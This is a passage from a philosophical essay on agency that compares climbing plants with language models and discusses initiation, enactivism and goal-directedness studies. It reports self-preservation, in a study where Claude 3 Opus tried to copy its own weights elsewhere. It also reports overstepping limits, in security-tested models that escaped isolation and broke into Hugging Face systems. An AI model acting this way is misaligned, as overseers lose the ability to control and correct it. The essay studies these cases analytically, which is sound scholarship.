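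In the third row, Wang and colleagues have replaced a feeling with an ability. The change is partly sensible, since a pea plant can't report how it feels, and Nachev and Hacker also explain voluntary movement by what a person can do. But their two-way power is an ability to move or refrain in the same situation. A tendril that uncurls from a smooth glass rod shows that it responds to glass, and a heater has a similar ability to stop when a room is warm. The example of a missing support is weaker still. Pea plants without one hardly decided to give up, since Bonato and colleagues report that they eventually stopped circling and fell over because they were leaning too far.

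None of this shows that plants lack goals, because Libet's criteria are too strict even for people. Wang and colleagues make a more promising argument using Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea of motor intentionality, which is purposeful bodily activity without reflection, such as shifting one's weight as a bus turns a corner. Whether plants do this too depends on how they regulate their movements, and the idea does not require those movements to start without a cue.

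### Objections to plant agency

Other critics doubt that a plant is unified enough to be an agent. Bianchi (2025), in *Plant Actions?*, describes an argument by Argyris Arnellos and Alvaro Moreno that a multicellular organism needs a nervous system to act as a whole. A Venus flytrap's leaf can close on an insect independently of the rest of the plant, so it may be wrong to say that the plant caught the insect. The worry that a movement can come from part of a thing without coming from the whole motivates the fourth reading of "internal".

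In 2004, when Richard Firn questioned whether plants are individuals, Anthony Trewavas gave a reply of this sort. A single leaf or root normally cannot survive alone, and plants coordinate their parts with electrical and chemical signals. The experiment with hanging poles gives him some support, because the way a pea's tendrils moved depended partly on what its roots could reach at the other end of the plant.

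Arnellos and Moreno also object that plants do not clearly separate dealing with their surroundings from building their own bodies. A cat can walk towards a mouse without growing, but a pea shoot moves towards a pole largely by growing. Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš (2016), in *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior*, think we should count some growth as behaviour. They define behaviour as the observable result of a living thing's choices in response to external or internal stimuli. By a choice they mean only that the living thing takes one of several possible courses, and they say that flipping a genetic switch can be a choice if the odds of it flipping depend on outside stimuli and the system's history.

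This answers the objection about growth but doesn't support the claim that plants have intentions. Cvrčková and colleagues recognise this when they say that choice in their sense implies no mind. They also see no problem with the view, common among biologists, that behaviour always responds to some stimulus. If that view is right, behaviour with an external trigger is not unusual in plants or animals.

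Bianchi wants to keep the word "agency" for plants without attributing beliefs or desires to them, and suggests that plants have a less integrated kind of individuality than animals. She also reports a study in which the Ngöbe, an indigenous people of Panama, were more willing than American students to say that plants act intentionally. The students tended to associate agency with hidden mental states, while the Ngöbe tended to associate it with communication and interaction. This suggests that the view that action starts in a mind is less universal than philosophers might suppose, though it does not show who is right about plants.

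She leaves open whether an intention explains how a climbing plant moves. One way to test this would be to keep the support the same and change only the plant's reason for approaching it. Bonato and colleagues tried something like this by comparing plants grown alone with pairs that shared a pot and a single pole. The paired plants approached more cautiously, and the one that reached the pole, which the researchers called the winner, moved faster than the other. They attribute the caution to a social intention. But a neighbour also takes up light, water and space in the soil, and any of these could change how a plant grows. The faster of two plants would also usually reach the pole first even if neither was competing for it.

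## Language models that run only when prompted

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes nothing until something sends it text, which is one reason some people deny that it acts. A pea shoot, by contrast, keeps circling whether or not there is a pole nearby.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example to explain how a language model responds to a text prompt. The system splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates how likely each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this with the longer text until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The numbers that the model acquired in training stay fixed, so producing a reply does not change the model.

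### The argument from initiation

The argument against counting such a model as an agent goes like this:

1. Acting includes initiating what one does.
2. A language model computes only when something outside it sends a prompt.
3. So a language model initiates nothing.
4. So a language model does not act.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, accepts something close to the first two steps. She writes that basic action in biological agents includes initiation, or spontaneous behaviour, which is "conspicuously lacking" in most publicly available language models. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) likewise describes traditional models as passively responding to queries. But Sekatskaya does not conclude that models are not agents, and she already calls some current ones "emergent agents". She says models lack initiation because engineers designed them to answer requests, and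 sees nothing to stop a machine from having it. She lists initiation among five capacities that a genuine digital agent would need.

Sekatskaya also gives a reason to doubt the first step. Every animal that can plan can also initiate action, because its ancestors had to look for food and avoid predators long before they could have complex thoughts. Language models developed in the opposite order, learning to reason from text while remaining passive. She infers that the link between initiating action and responding to reasons is an accident of evolution. She seems right about reasoning, but her argument doesn't show that something that reasons without initiating action is acting.

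A simpler problem with the argument is that "initiating" can mean two things. If it means starting without an external cue, the first step is the same as the spontaneity requirement, which implies that the sprinter doesn't act either. If it means that something inside the agent produces the movement after the cue, the third step no longer follows. A prompt changes the model's internal state, and that state produces the reply, much as the light in Dretske's example worked through a state of the rat. A causal theorist would still ask whether the model's state is mental, which is a different objection.

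### A user and a timer

Suppose a gardener sends a model tonight's weather forecast and asks whether she should cover her tomatoes. The next evening, a timer she has set sends the same question with a forecast that happens to be identical. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the state of a standard model with fixed settings depends only on the tokens it has processed. The model is therefore in the same state on both evenings, and any given reply is as likely on the second as on the first. So if the model acts when the gardener sends the prompt, it also acts when the timer sends it.

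With the timer, the prompt still comes from outside the model, but from inside the larger system that includes both. Starting without an outside cue isn't enough for initiation, because a lawn sprinkler on a timer does the same, and nobody thinks the sprinkler is acting. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) counts a schedule as an outside trigger, along with requests and commands. Ferreira says most current systems cannot judge whether anything needs doing now, and if so when and how.

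The gardener could get closer to that by using the timer differently. Starting at midnight, the timer sends the model the greenhouse temperature once a minute, along with a question about whether to do anything. The model replies "wait" until 2:40, then says the heater should go on, and a program switches it on. The timer sends a prompt just before this, but it also sends one before each "wait", so it does little to explain why the heater comes on at 2:40.

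| Arrangement | Prompt from outside the model? | Prompt from outside the whole system? | What determines when something happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener asks | yes | yes | the gardener |
| The timer asks once, at a set hour | yes | no | the timer |
| The timer asks every minute | yes | no | the temperature and the model's replies |

The last arrangement looks most like agency, although the model still never runs without a prompt. A simple thermostat could also have switched on the heater, so Ferreira would want the system to respond to more of its surroundings by weighing the temperature against factors such as the cost of fuel or a note that the greenhouse is empty. Ferreira also allows that a system that acts only when told can meet the minimum for being an agent.

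### Where the agent would be

The example leaves open whether the agent would be the model alone or the model together with the program that runs it. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the model alone lacks even the kind of agency a thermostat has. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, but a language model can't affect anything until a person or a program connects it to the world. Ferreira identifies the agent with the whole organised loop of behaviour. Sekatskaya prefers to treat the individual conversation as the thinking subject, because beliefs and intentions can carry forward within it. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is, since it could be the text, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware that runs them.

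An experiment by Shkolnikov gives some support to looking beyond the model. He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only that they had done so. When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Every run had reached the same state before he asked, so the models could not have been reporting an earlier choice. When the text specified the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

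If the model decides at midnight to check the greenhouse again at three, the decision is lost unless the program records it and sends it back to the model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals.

Shkolnikov proposes testing whether an objective belongs to the model by removing the program around it. If the system then stops persisting at its task, he attributes the objective to something outside the model. That inference seems hasty, because the man in *Memento* might abandon his search if he lost his notes, but it would still have been his search. The test shows that the model cannot keep up the task alone, which is a good reason to treat the whole system as the candidate agent.

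### A self-maintaining individual

The enactivists think neither a timer nor a larger boundary would solve the main problem. Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions from 2009: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

A language model fails the first condition because it does not produce or maintain itself. People and machines keep it running, and nothing it does affects whether it continues to exist. It fails the condition about norms because nothing is at stake for it. Giving a wrong answer leaves the model unchanged, whereas a bacterium that cannot find sugar eventually falls apart. Engineers set the standard of error used to train the model. Models can often find their own mistakes when asked, but Barandiaran and Almendros say that they never notice one unprompted.

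Of the three conditions, language models come closest to meeting interactional asymmetry, which concerns initiation. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a model as rolling downhill after a push from the prompt. However, each token it produces becomes part of the text that determines the next, so in the right setting it can partly shape its own course. Adding memory, planning and tools makes it more of a source of its own activity. A timer might also help a little with this condition, but not with the other two.

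Sekatskaya would dispute the claim that models have no norms of their own. She cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that define it, to another location in 35% to 80% of the cases where it had the opportunity. Without information about new training that might change it, it tried 0.5% of the time. She takes this to show that the model values self-preservation, in the sense that its internal states lead it to protect its continuity.

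This is evidence that models can produce self-protective behaviour, but it would not satisfy an enactivist, because the bacterium exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, whereas a stored copy of the model would last just as long if the model never ran again.

A program that sold translations, paid for its own server and was lost for good if it ran out of money would have something to lose by translating badly. Barandiaran and Almendros might still deny that it is an individual, because it would buy its parts rather than make them. But it would come closer to meeting their conditions than a chatbot with a timer, even if it worked only when a customer sent it a document.

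### An objective that belongs to the system

Shkolnikov requires less for agency than the enactivists do. He defines it as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and says this need not involve consciousness or free will. He argues that training and the prompt explain what a model does, and that random sampling affects which reply it gives but doesn't supply an objective. He thinks no existing experiment on deception has shown that a model has its own objective, because one from outside would explain the behaviour equally well.

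He compares his definition to Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for that reason. But Davidson required only that the reason cause the action, wherever the reason came from. A daughter who becomes a doctor because her parents brought her up to want it is still pursuing her own goal. If an objective had to originate in the system, it would be hard to find a person who had one, because genes, upbringing and circumstances shape what people want.

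Shkolnikov might answer that the surroundings of living things do not completely determine their internal states, as he says of bacteria and Venus flytraps. That is true of their states, but natural selection may still have fixed their objectives. A better distinction would rest on how an objective works now. There is little reason to call an aim a model's own if the model drops it as soon as the prompt stops mentioning it, but there would be more reason if the model kept it across many different prompts, even though it would still need a prompt each time.

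### Many steps from one prompt

People who argue that these systems are agents often point to what the systems do after the prompt. In a typical case, a user asks the system to fix a software bug. The model produces a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces another command. This can continue for hundreds of steps. After the first step, which the user triggers, each step responds to what the system has just done.

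Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this sort of ability functional agency. A system has it if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't have functional agency because it cannot adapt, but a language model does to a modest degree. They say explicitly that this is autonomy in choosing means, and that the system need not set its own goals.

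A taxi driver has this kind of autonomy. His passenger chooses the destination and tells him when to leave, but he picks the route and avoids roadworks, and he is clearly the one driving. If guidance is what matters for action, a system that detects a failed command and tries another is arguably acting too.

Correction also matters in practice. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that mistakes can build up when no person is there to catch them. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs an error, its chance of getting through 50 steps without one is:

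0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. The model itself may run for much less or more time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These results show how much a model can do after one instruction, but not whose goal it is pursuing.

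Shkolnikov discusses a more alarming case, in which models being tested on whether they could exploit security flaws escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He regards this as strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of malicious agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and a program kept calling the models. He may be right about malice, but the models were supposed to stay isolated, so the route they took was not part of their instructions. On the guidance view, this supports saying that the systems acted.

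### Two measures of goal-directedness

Two studies have tried to measure how far language models pursue a goal once they have one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

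Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Given how well the model measures, it should reach 18 cm, but it reaches 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement was noisy, with a typical error of 10%, but a model could measure a block any number of times and average the results. They first tested individual skills, such as measuring, then set larger tasks that combined them.

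Most models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, but built its towers after measuring each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models were current in early 2025, so newer ones may do better. A low score could also mean that a model was pursuing something else, such as short answers, which its training may have encouraged.

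In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined the model's internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through simple mazes, one square at a time, towards a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having.

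The researchers then trained a second program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70% accurate and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. The evidence that it used this map is weaker, because altering its activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered all its layers at once.

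Neither measure tests whether the model initiates action. The researchers put the goal in the prompt, and their programs prompted the model for each move, so the scores would have been the same if a timer had started every session. An extra task by Everitt and colleagues came closest to testing initiation. They made a tower of up to 15 blocks fall before the model had finished building it, and the model could then give up or start again. Models that scored higher on other tasks generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. But the model made its next move only after the program sent it a message that the tower had fallen.
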